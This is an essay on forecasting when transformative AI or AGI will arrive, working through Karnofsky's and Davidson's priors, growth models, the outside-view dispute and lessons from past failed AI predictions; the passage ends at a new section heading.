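Karnofsky counts centuries instead of people. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on what counts as human, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, and the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. Raising a chance of 1 in 10 million to 15% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 million.

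The usual reply is that we live very early. The figure of 1 in 10 million assumes that the decisive century is equally likely to be any one in the sequence, which leaves only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is among the first thousand. That is hard to believe of a species that went from farming to computers in a hundred centuries. Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next thousand centuries, or to give this a 10% chance of happening within the next hundred. Under either guess, an average century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most for the launch.

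This raises the prior ten-thousandfold without any reference to AI, but the new figure depends on the guess about the galaxy. Someone who doubts that humans will ever settle other stars has no reason to accept it. Karnofsky also grants that 1 in 1,000 is still about a hundred times too low for his purposes. To close the gap, he points to other ways this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than another 80 centuries or so.

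Few AI forecasts assume that no later century will matter more. Transformative AI only has to match the agricultural or industrial revolution, so someone can expect it by 2060 and still think bigger revolutions could follow. MacAskill's argument therefore challenges Karnofsky's claim about the galaxy but does very little to challenge his timeline.

### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a prior for when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what this person should expect next.

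Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of AGI without examining the details. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and begins by assuming that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, from the end of 1956 to the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But at the start of research it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project.

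Davidson corrects this by allowing for how hard the project looked at the outset. In the version he prefers, we begin as if we had already seen one success and *b* failures. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/(*b* + 1), so

$$b=\frac{1}{\text{first-year chance}}-1$$

After *n* real failures, the chance of failing again next year is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). To get the chance of failing in every one of the next *m* years, we multiply:

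$$\frac{b+n}{b+n+1}\times\frac{b+n+1}{b+n+2}\times\dots\times\frac{b+n+m-1}{b+n+m}=\frac{b+n}{b+n+m}$$

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. Subtracting the result from 1 leaves the chance of success within *m* years:

$$P=\frac{m}{b+n+m}$$

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, *b* is 299. Setting *n* = 64 and *m* = 16 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The first column of results below matches Davidson's own figures. The other columns apply the same formula from the end of 2026, assuming that year ends without AGI.

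| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 | AGI by 2042, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 is lower in 2026 than it was in 2020 because six of the sixteen years have passed. If the window stays the same length, another six years without AGI barely changes the chance, unless the starting estimate is as optimistic as Laplace's rule.

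Someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving within a year would, after 64 years without it, have lowered the chance for the following year only to 1 in 364. Decades of failed attempts therefore count against a person who expected quick success, but they are weak evidence for a very low probability. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% would have to have thought in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries.

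A sceptic could count failed trials from before 1956, because people have tried to automate their work since antiquity. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally cuts the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year does now. When Davidson weights the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technical progress, they amount to only 139 to 220 modern years. Starting from 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3%.

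Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first-year chance, and Davidson admits that his arguments for any particular value are fairly weak. He thinks the most relevant comparison is with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures. This comparison alone gives him an optimistic first-year chance of 1 in 50, a conservative one of 1 in 300 and a lower bound of 1 in 3,000. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 12% for the optimistic estimate to 0.5% for the lower bound.

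Davidson's other comparisons narrow the range a little. If history contains two developments that transformed work and society the way AGI might, and the likelihood of such developments rises in step with technical progress, the first-year chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures are proved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

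### Counting researchers and computation

A year in which a hundred people work on a problem should count for less than a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster, at about 11% a year by one count of published papers, and so fits about 2.5 times as many trials into each year. If each year counts as *k* ordinary years, the formula becomes

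$$P=\frac{km}{b+k(n+m)}$$

With *k* = 2.5 and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, this gives 40/499, or 8%, as Davidson finds. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because the faster pace also means more past failures. If the field kept growing at 11%, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026, would be 5%.

He also treats each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system as a trial. He counts five doublings of computation as worth one doubling of total research effort. He bases this loosely on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. This method gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more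 than $100 million, so the $100 million assumption has already proved much too low.

Davidson's central estimate for computation is higher still, at 15%, mainly because he gives half the weight to models that start counting failures only recently, once developers had enough computing power for AGI to be a realistic possibility, and so exclude most of them. Combining the three kinds of trial, and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, he considers anything from 1% to 18% reasonable.

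Evidence about AI itself would need a likelihood ratio of about 7 to raise the probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 13% to 50%, and a ratio of 8 to raise the probability by 2100 from 20% to two in three. These ratios give some support to Karnofsky's claim that the burden of proof is not enormous.

The burden of proof is much heavier for a forecast of a single year. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the prior for AGI arriving in 2027 is 1 in 370 if we count years and about 1 in 190 if we count research effort. To reach even odds, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio between about 190 and 370. The AI Futures Project's milestone for 2027, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is narrower than AGI and deserves a somewhat higher prior, but its forecasters still need much better evidence than someone who forecasts AGI by 2060.

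### Objections to the calculation

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) uses diagrams to explain Davidson's model as a series of trials. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy called the approach useless, because it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI or to give it a probability that affects all the later ones. It is hard to say how likely AGI was to arrive in 1957. But we can choose *b* without doing so, since it is also the number of years of effort after which success becomes as likely as not. Giving the field a 25% chance of success in its first century, for example, means choosing a *b* of 300. That 25% is still a guess, but people can at least argue about it.

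Another worry is that the method would make any fantasy look likely. Davidson considers the search for the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. His method gives the search a tiny chance of success because it began long ago, few people now work on it and most experts think the stone is impossible. By contrast, most experts think AGI is feasible in principle.

Sceptics have a better objection, which is that AGI may require several independent breakthroughs. Davidson finds that this barely changes the forecast if we don't know how many remain, since there might be only one. If we know that three remain, and each has Laplace's 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of getting all three is 0.8%. The commenter who told Chappell that current models lack a crucial ability could strengthen his case by listing two more, but he would also have to show that the three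 are independent. Developers have often improved several abilities at once by training a larger model, and if one advance could supply all three, the chance would stay near 20%.

A reader of the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the prior was too low. The reader argued that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within the final doubling, so anyone who asks the question is probably close to the end. MacAskill also treats us as a random draw from a population, but he chooses a different population and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. An enthusiast in 1970 could have made the same argument as the reader. The argument also assumes that interest will stop growing because AGI has arrived, not because people lose interest.

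### Two centuries of steady growth

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. Karnofsky thinks AI that can automate research could raise annual growth to 100% or more, and economists can reasonably ask why something so unlike the past should happen.

Economic growth looks less steady over a longer period. Hanson divides economic history into eras of foraging, farming and industry. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the first era, every 1,000 years in the second and every 15 years in the third. Another jump in the growth rate of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are too few to tell when a third will come, or whether it will come at all.

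David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extrapolates the long-run acceleration of economic growth and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman advises reading this projection loosely, since his model can't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. Recent data are also evidence against it. World output grew by nearly 6% a year in the mid-1960s and now grows by only about 3%, although the economy has doubled three times since then. In earlier history, three doublings normally brought faster growth.

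A standard equation for research helps to explain how growth could be steady now and explosive later:

$$\dot A=\delta L A^{\phi}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if they make later ones harder. Davidson follows economists who infer from twentieth-century data that φ is below 1. In that case technology can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows at a rate *g*, the growth rate of technology settles at *g*/(1 − φ). With φ at −1, for example, the number of researchers has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%.

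Now suppose machines can do all the work, including the research. In a simple model, output is *A* times the stock of machines, and firms reinvest a share *s* of output in more machines. The stock then grows at rate *sA*. Better technology makes the stock grow faster, and the additional machines do more research, which improves technology again. Growth accelerates even though φ is below 1.

On this account, growth would have been steady for the past two centuries whether or not full automation was coming, so that steadiness is poor evidence against it. The account's weak point is its assumption that all tasks will be automated. If a few essential tasks still need people, or if energy or laboratory space runs short, those bottlenecks will limit the whole economy. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) finds both explosive growth (more than 30% a year) and stagnation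 plausible this century.

Growth figures are stronger evidence against very early dates than against later ones. If AI were about to transform the economy, we would expect it to be adding noticeably to output already. Karnofsky accepts this and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. The argument is weaker against forecasts in which companies automate their own research first and sell the results later.

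### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" despite their importance. They argue that AI's effects will take decades to unfold, because people and institutions change slowly even when invention is fast. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades.

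The writer Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than this account suggests. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of the *AI 2027* forecasters in a statement of common ground. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about whether such a system is coming soon.

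The comparison with electricity is a good reason to expect a long delay between building a capable AI system and transforming the economy, and so to expect transformative AI later than AGI. It is less informative about when an AI company will automate its own research, since the company can use its own software without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganize.

### The dispute over the outside view

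These comparisons all attempt an outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that people were using the phrase to end conversations. He accepted the method for cases that closely resemble one another, such as estimating how long a familiar kind of project will take. With something as new as advanced AI, one person can choose the industrial revolution as the reference class and another failed prophecies. If both refuse to discuss the details because details belong to the inside view, they cannot settle which comparison is better.

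Davidson's figures support the complaint. Using a single reference class (ambitious technologies with a serious field behind them), he produced forecasts that differ by a factor of more than twenty. After choosing the class, he still had to decide which cases belonged in it and how closely AGI resembled them.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the specific method they are using. The term had come to cover several methods, including comparing similar cases, extrapolating trends, deferring to the majority and distrusting whatever sounds strange. He argued that good results from one of these methods don't justify trusting the others. For example, if forecasters do well by checking how often similar projects finish on time, their success is no reason to trust someone who dismisses a claim for being weird.

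Dropping the term "outside view" is sensible advice, and it would have helped here, because MacAskill samples from a population, Davidson updates on failures and Roodman fits a curve, and these methods can go wrong in different ways. Sceptics who worry that forecasters will more easily persuade themselves of extraordinary claims without the term can still ask how often similar forecasts came true. That question is harder to dismiss than a general appeal to the outside view.

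Karnofsky's broader objection to such rules is that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that dismisses every claim to do so would reliably mislead them. That is true, but the rule about startups also misled anyone who applied it to Google, and it was still a good rule. A low prior does harm when people refuse to revise it, as Karnofsky fears they will if they demand overwhelming evidence that may not arrive in time.

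### The burden on believers

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that believers in transformative AI bear a heavier burden than most people realize. They divide the debate between "transformationalists" and "skeptics", who in their view disagree mainly about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognize it, over what timescales anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. They argue that someone who expects AGI soon must believe that non-biological intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that history works much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially.

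A forecast of transformative AI doesn't need all of these claims, though it would face a serious burden if it did. A machine that designs effective drugs will change medicine whether or not philosophers consider it intelligent. Davidson's prior assumes no law of history. It requires that AGI be possible, and he allows for the chance that it isn't. He also relies on continued growth in research and computing, but only until the date of the forecast.

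Fisher and Severini's case is stronger against people who call the transformation inevitable. They trace that idea to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that technical progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that each technology eventually levels off but argues that its successors keep overall progress exponential, and he extends the pattern back to the Big Bang. Fitting curves to past progress cannot justify certainty that the transformation will happen. Fisher and Severini concede that the weaker claim, that transformation is probable, is easier to defend.

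Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024) also disputes a narrower claim than its place in debates about timelines might suggest, namely that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad invokes the Sagan standard early on to argue that such a strong claim about sustained, accelerating growth needs a great deal of support, but he doesn't treat the standard as a refutation. His further reasons for doubt are that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that large increases in computing power tend to bring only modest gains in performance.

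This is a fair use of the standard, because acceleration through several orders of magnitude is a detailed prediction that conflicts with the diminishing returns researchers find in many fields. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the research workforce has to double every 13 years to keep progress steady. Copies of an AI researcher might multiply faster than that, so the estimate doesn't rule out acceleration. But anyone who predicts acceleration needs to show that the copies would multiply that fast.

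Thorstad's evidence from performance is less secure, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. He notes that chess programs have needed exponentially more computation for roughly linear gains in rating. But every 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. There may be no right scale for intelligence, which is a problem both for people who predict an intelligence explosion and for people who predict slow growth.

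Transformative AI could arrive without a singularity. If AI tripled the pace of research and then met diminishing returns, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, but the world might still change as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

Sceptics who expect AI to level off before it transforms anything have to explain why the limit lies below that point. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to settle at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his number notional, and he was right that adoption must level off somewhere, since it can't pass 100%. But fitting an S-curve to AI's progress so far doesn't explain why AI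 would level off before it becomes transformative.

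## Rules drawn from failed predictions

Researchers and futurists have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed without it. People who hear a new date therefore often answer that "they said this before and were wrong". The remark leaves out part of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People made forecasts like this one in the past.
2. Those forecasts turned out to be wrong.
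3. Whatever made them wrong probably affects this one too.
4. So this one is probably wrong.

Anyone can check the first two premises against the historical record. People seldom state the third, but the argument fails without it. If a bridge collapsed because a foundry made bad iron, the collapse is a good reason to distrust other bridges made with that foundry's iron, but a poor reason to distrust a steel bridge from somewhere else.

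### What the early forecasters predicted

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous predictions to their original sources to find out whether today's forecasts need correcting for past hype. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some of the forecasts deserve their reputation for hype. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. In 1970 he made a similar forecast for 1994, give or take ten years.

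Other forecasts have been exaggerated in retelling. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach quotes Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and a colleague who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation,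 and that forecast failed too.

Researchers in general were more cautious than their most famous colleagues. In a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the research project AI Impacts, puts the survey's median at fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. The project's collection of public statements contains only six from before 1980, and all six predicted AI in less than thirty years. This gap makes sense because people with exciting forecasts have more reason to publish them. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers don't mention timing.

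The boom of the early 1980s is even weaker evidence. Companies were then investing in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. Muehlhauser thinks the hype was mainly about whether these would make money, and the collection of forecasts he examined has only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn their own field against promising too much. The claim that the field has promised AGI in every decade is therefore mistaken. A few prominent scientists made bad forecasts in the field's first fifteen years or so, and most of their successors learned from those mistakes.

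### Always twenty years away

The third premise would still hold if forecasters have always used the same bad method, such as naming a date that feels comfortably distant. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for signs of this in 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI. The predictions had been gathered by the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance of AI if the forecaster stated one. If a forecaster predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

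Experts' predictions of when AGI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts did better than anyone else, and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. They also had a theoretical reason to expect experts to have no advantage, since experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and people who predict AGI's arrival get almost no feedback.

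The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala apparently misread a column, taking it to show whether the predictor was an expert when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Good and Kurzweil appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. He found that 54% of predictions from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. He still saw a preference for that range in every group but the last, though he called the data incredibly sparse.

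Predicted dates also differ by profession. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median prediction since 2000 is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know something the others don't, but even if everyone's guesses were unbiased, people who happened to think AGI was close would be more likely to work on it. People who volunteer forecasts also seem to give earlier dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys of similar people give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do. Anyone who learns about timelines mainly from people who write about them might reasonably add a few years to the dates they read.

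The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, because predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predicted AI in ten years, ten predicted it in twenty and ten in thirty. By the end of 2010, thirty ten-year predictions, twenty twenty-year predictions and ten thirty-year predictions would have failed. Half the failures would be ten-year predictions, although these made up only a third of all predictions. So if the failures resemble the whole collection, as they do in MIRI's data, people's forecasting habits have probably changed. AI Impacts therefore rejects the inference that recent forecasters are making the same errors. It also reports that predictions from before and after 2000 place AI about equally far in the future, which might suggest that forecasters had learned little. But most of the predictions were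 made within twenty years of one another, so not much could have changed.

A predicted date can keep receding even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year should say that it is as likely as not to arrive within twenty years. If a year passes without it, and nothing else changes their mind, they should say "twenty years" again. This defence works only for people who admitted from the start that the wait might be much longer, not for someone who was 90% sure of AGI within twenty years.

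Another theory is that forecasters' predictions reflect a hope that technology will save them. In 2007, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the idea that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the latest date at which they themselves will still be alive. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea grew out of Pattie Maes's survey of people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers. The predicted dates reportedly matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

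Forecasts of human-level AI don't fit the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of it. If the law held, older people would also predict shorter waits, since they have less time left. But in MIRI's collection, which AI Impacts cut from 95 predictions to 65, the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017). The law might still hold for mind uploading, which would save a forecaster's life more directly than AGI would. These tests also don't rule out milder wishful thinking, such as a preference for early dates at every age.

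### A rule that is almost always right

A listener could ignore this history and deny every forecast of upheaval. Scott Alexander considers this policy in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". One of his characters is a security guard at a shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Every noise the guard hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is now right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander says that a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could replace him.

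The guard is usually right only because robberies are rare. He says "no robbers" whether or not there are any, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless as evidence.

The adviser with the better record can even be the less useful one. Alexander imagines a kingdom with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. One adviser always says it is safe, and he is right in 99.9% of years. Suppose a second adviser raises the alarm in 80% of the years with an eruption and in 2% of the others, which makes her right in about 98% of years. A queen who promotes advisers on their record will choose the first. But the second adviser's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to nearly 4%, which may well justify moving people off the slopes. The first adviser's reassurance provides no information, yet he and successors who repeat it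 have a 61% chance of getting through 500 years without a mistake.

In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz doubts that a futurist who denies every change would do as well as Alexander supposes. Strange things happen fairly often, and a forecaster who gave each of them almost no chance would soon have a terrible score. How terrible depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when something assigned a 0% chance happens. The Brier score, which averages squared errors, penalizes misses on rare events much less. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, always saying 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.001, while correctly saying 0.1% gives 0.000999, which is only slightly better because lower scores are better.

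Mowshowitz's other points are harder to answer. A rule against perpetual-motion machines will be right every time, but a rule against every odd-sounding medical treatment might be right only 90% of the time, so someone has to decide where each rule applies. He also thinks the rock can help people who would otherwise panic. A new guard who took every noise for a burglar would do better with the rock, if he ignored it when he heard glass breaking.

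The prediction "There will be no AGI this year" has been correct every year since the field began. It would have the same record today whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128, so the record does little to distinguish those cases. The years of failure are still some evidence, as Davidson's calculation showed, but someone who has already lowered their prior because of them can't count them again by citing the rule's record.

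### False alarms about other things

People sometimes support the rule with examples unrelated to AI. They cite past panics over coffee, overpopulation and global cooling, and conclude that the fear of AI will pass too. Alexander finds this baffling, because everyone already knew that some fears had been groundless and so learns nothing from another example. He can also list dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco and lead in petrol. To get any support from the panics, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers by enough to matter.

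How the speaker found the example also matters. If someone picked a past alarm at random and it proved false, that would be slight evidence that alarms are usually false, but a false alarm they went looking for is no evidence, because they were bound to find one. Alexander admits that his own side also goes looking for examples that suit it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This confirms what everyone already accepted, that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible.

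The best reply to Alexander is that some past failures do share a cause with the present forecast, even though coffee and AI have no more in common than any other two things people have feared. If the same person has repeatedly made the same kind of forecast and been wrong each time, the most likely explanation is their poor judgement. Likewise, if forecasts made with the same method keep failing, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the method. For example, several early forecasters seem to have assumed that a machine good at chess would be close to general intelligence. The success of chess programs refuted that assumption, so later forecasters could no longer rely on it.

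### Self-driving next year

Elon Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars show when it is reasonable to discount a forecaster's claims. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened, and almost every year he again promised full autonomy within about a year. When Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car to supervise it.

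Suppose a listener starts out thinking that Musk's predicted dates are equally likely to be good, meaning 70% come true, or poor, meaning 10% do. A failure has a 30% chance if his dates are good and a 90% chance if they are poor, so each one triples the odds that they are poor. After three failures those odds are 27 to 1, and the listener should give his next date only about a 12% chance. This calculation overstates the evidence a little, because a single mistaken belief about cameras or software could have caused several of the failures. But Musk had time to notice the mistake before each new forecast.

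The discount applies to Musk's dates, not to self-driving cars in general, because forecasts from someone with a poor record are almost no evidence for or against a technology. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so anyone who had concluded from Musk's record that such taxis were decades away would have been wrong.

The same discount is harder to justify for current AGI forecasts. Kokotajlo's revisions from 2018 to 2022 all moved his date closer, and none of his medians from those years has passed yet. The revisions are a reason to doubt his precision, but they aren't a series of failed predictions.

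Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a less clear case. In 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In February 2025 he expected the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The second milestone is much harder than the first, and the first forecast arguably came true. Some critics treat the two as a single failed forecast that stays about two years away.

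### Clarke's and Amara's laws

Some rules are based on the opposite lesson from old predictions. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1962 that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Clarke's examples included experts who declared powered flight or space travel hopeless shortly before someone managed it.

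These examples have the same weakness as the coffee panic, because Clarke was looking for failures. We remember Rutherford's remark because it proved wrong, but we rarely mention the many physicists who correctly said that a perpetual-motion machine wouldn't work. To test the law, someone would have to collect declarations of impossibility before knowing how they turned out, and nobody seems to have done this. Isaac Asimov later added the sensible qualification that if the public rallies around an idea with great fervour, the elderly scientists who reject it are probably right. The AI forecasts don't support Clarke's emphasis on age either, since forecasters' ages were uncorrelated with how long they expected AI to take.

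The early AI debate suggests a better use for Clarke's law, which is to ask exactly what the critic is calling impossible. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked contemporary AI research in a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers largely ignored him, but Muehlhauser read the report fifty years later and judged its criticisms mostly correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Several of his claims would support Clarke's law if taken literally, but as he meant them, they were better than most of the forecasts he was criticizing.

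Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already suggested a reason for the long-run underestimate when he wrote that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Suppose people expect a technology's effect to increase by 10 units a year, while the true effect starts at 1 unit and doubles annually. After three years they expect 30 units and get 8. After six they expect 60 and get 64, and after eight they expect 80 and get 256.

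The numbers in the example were chosen to make it work. Amara's law doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so people can use it to dismiss almost any disappointment as temporary. They also tend to illustrate it with technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the internet, and leave out those that disappointed in the long run too. Better evidence is hard to get. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that even when they are precise, it can be difficult to find out what happened.

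The short-run half is easier to check, and the results are mixed. Levermore (2023) compared AI's progress with the milestones experts forecast in a 2016 survey, and judged that it had been faster than expected in text generation and coding but slower in game playing and robotics. A general rule that short-run forecasts are too optimistic would have misled people about the language models that now dominate the debate.

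### Sceptics who were wrong

Sceptics have made failed forecasts too. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The leading models could solve less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had seen some of the hardest problems and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, on which the best model initially scored about 5%. In September 2026, less than two years after Tao's forecast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

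Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025.

The economist Bryan Caplan's slightly earlier case is the closest to Alexander's rock. Caplan had won a long series of public bets, often by expecting less change than other people. In January 2023 he bet that no AI would earn an A on five of six of his midterm exams by early 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on one of them about two months later. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. He had earned his record mostly on questions about politics and economics, where betting on the status quo works well.

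The argument from past failure has to meet the same conditions when believers use it against sceptics. Tao's mistake is some reason to doubt the next person who expects a low score on a mathematics benchmark to stay low for years. It is much weaker evidence against someone who thinks AI will be slow to automate research, because FrontierMath consists of set problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers also have to choose their own problems and often wait months to learn whether an idea was any good.

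## Sinclair's razor: what it says and when the inference is sound

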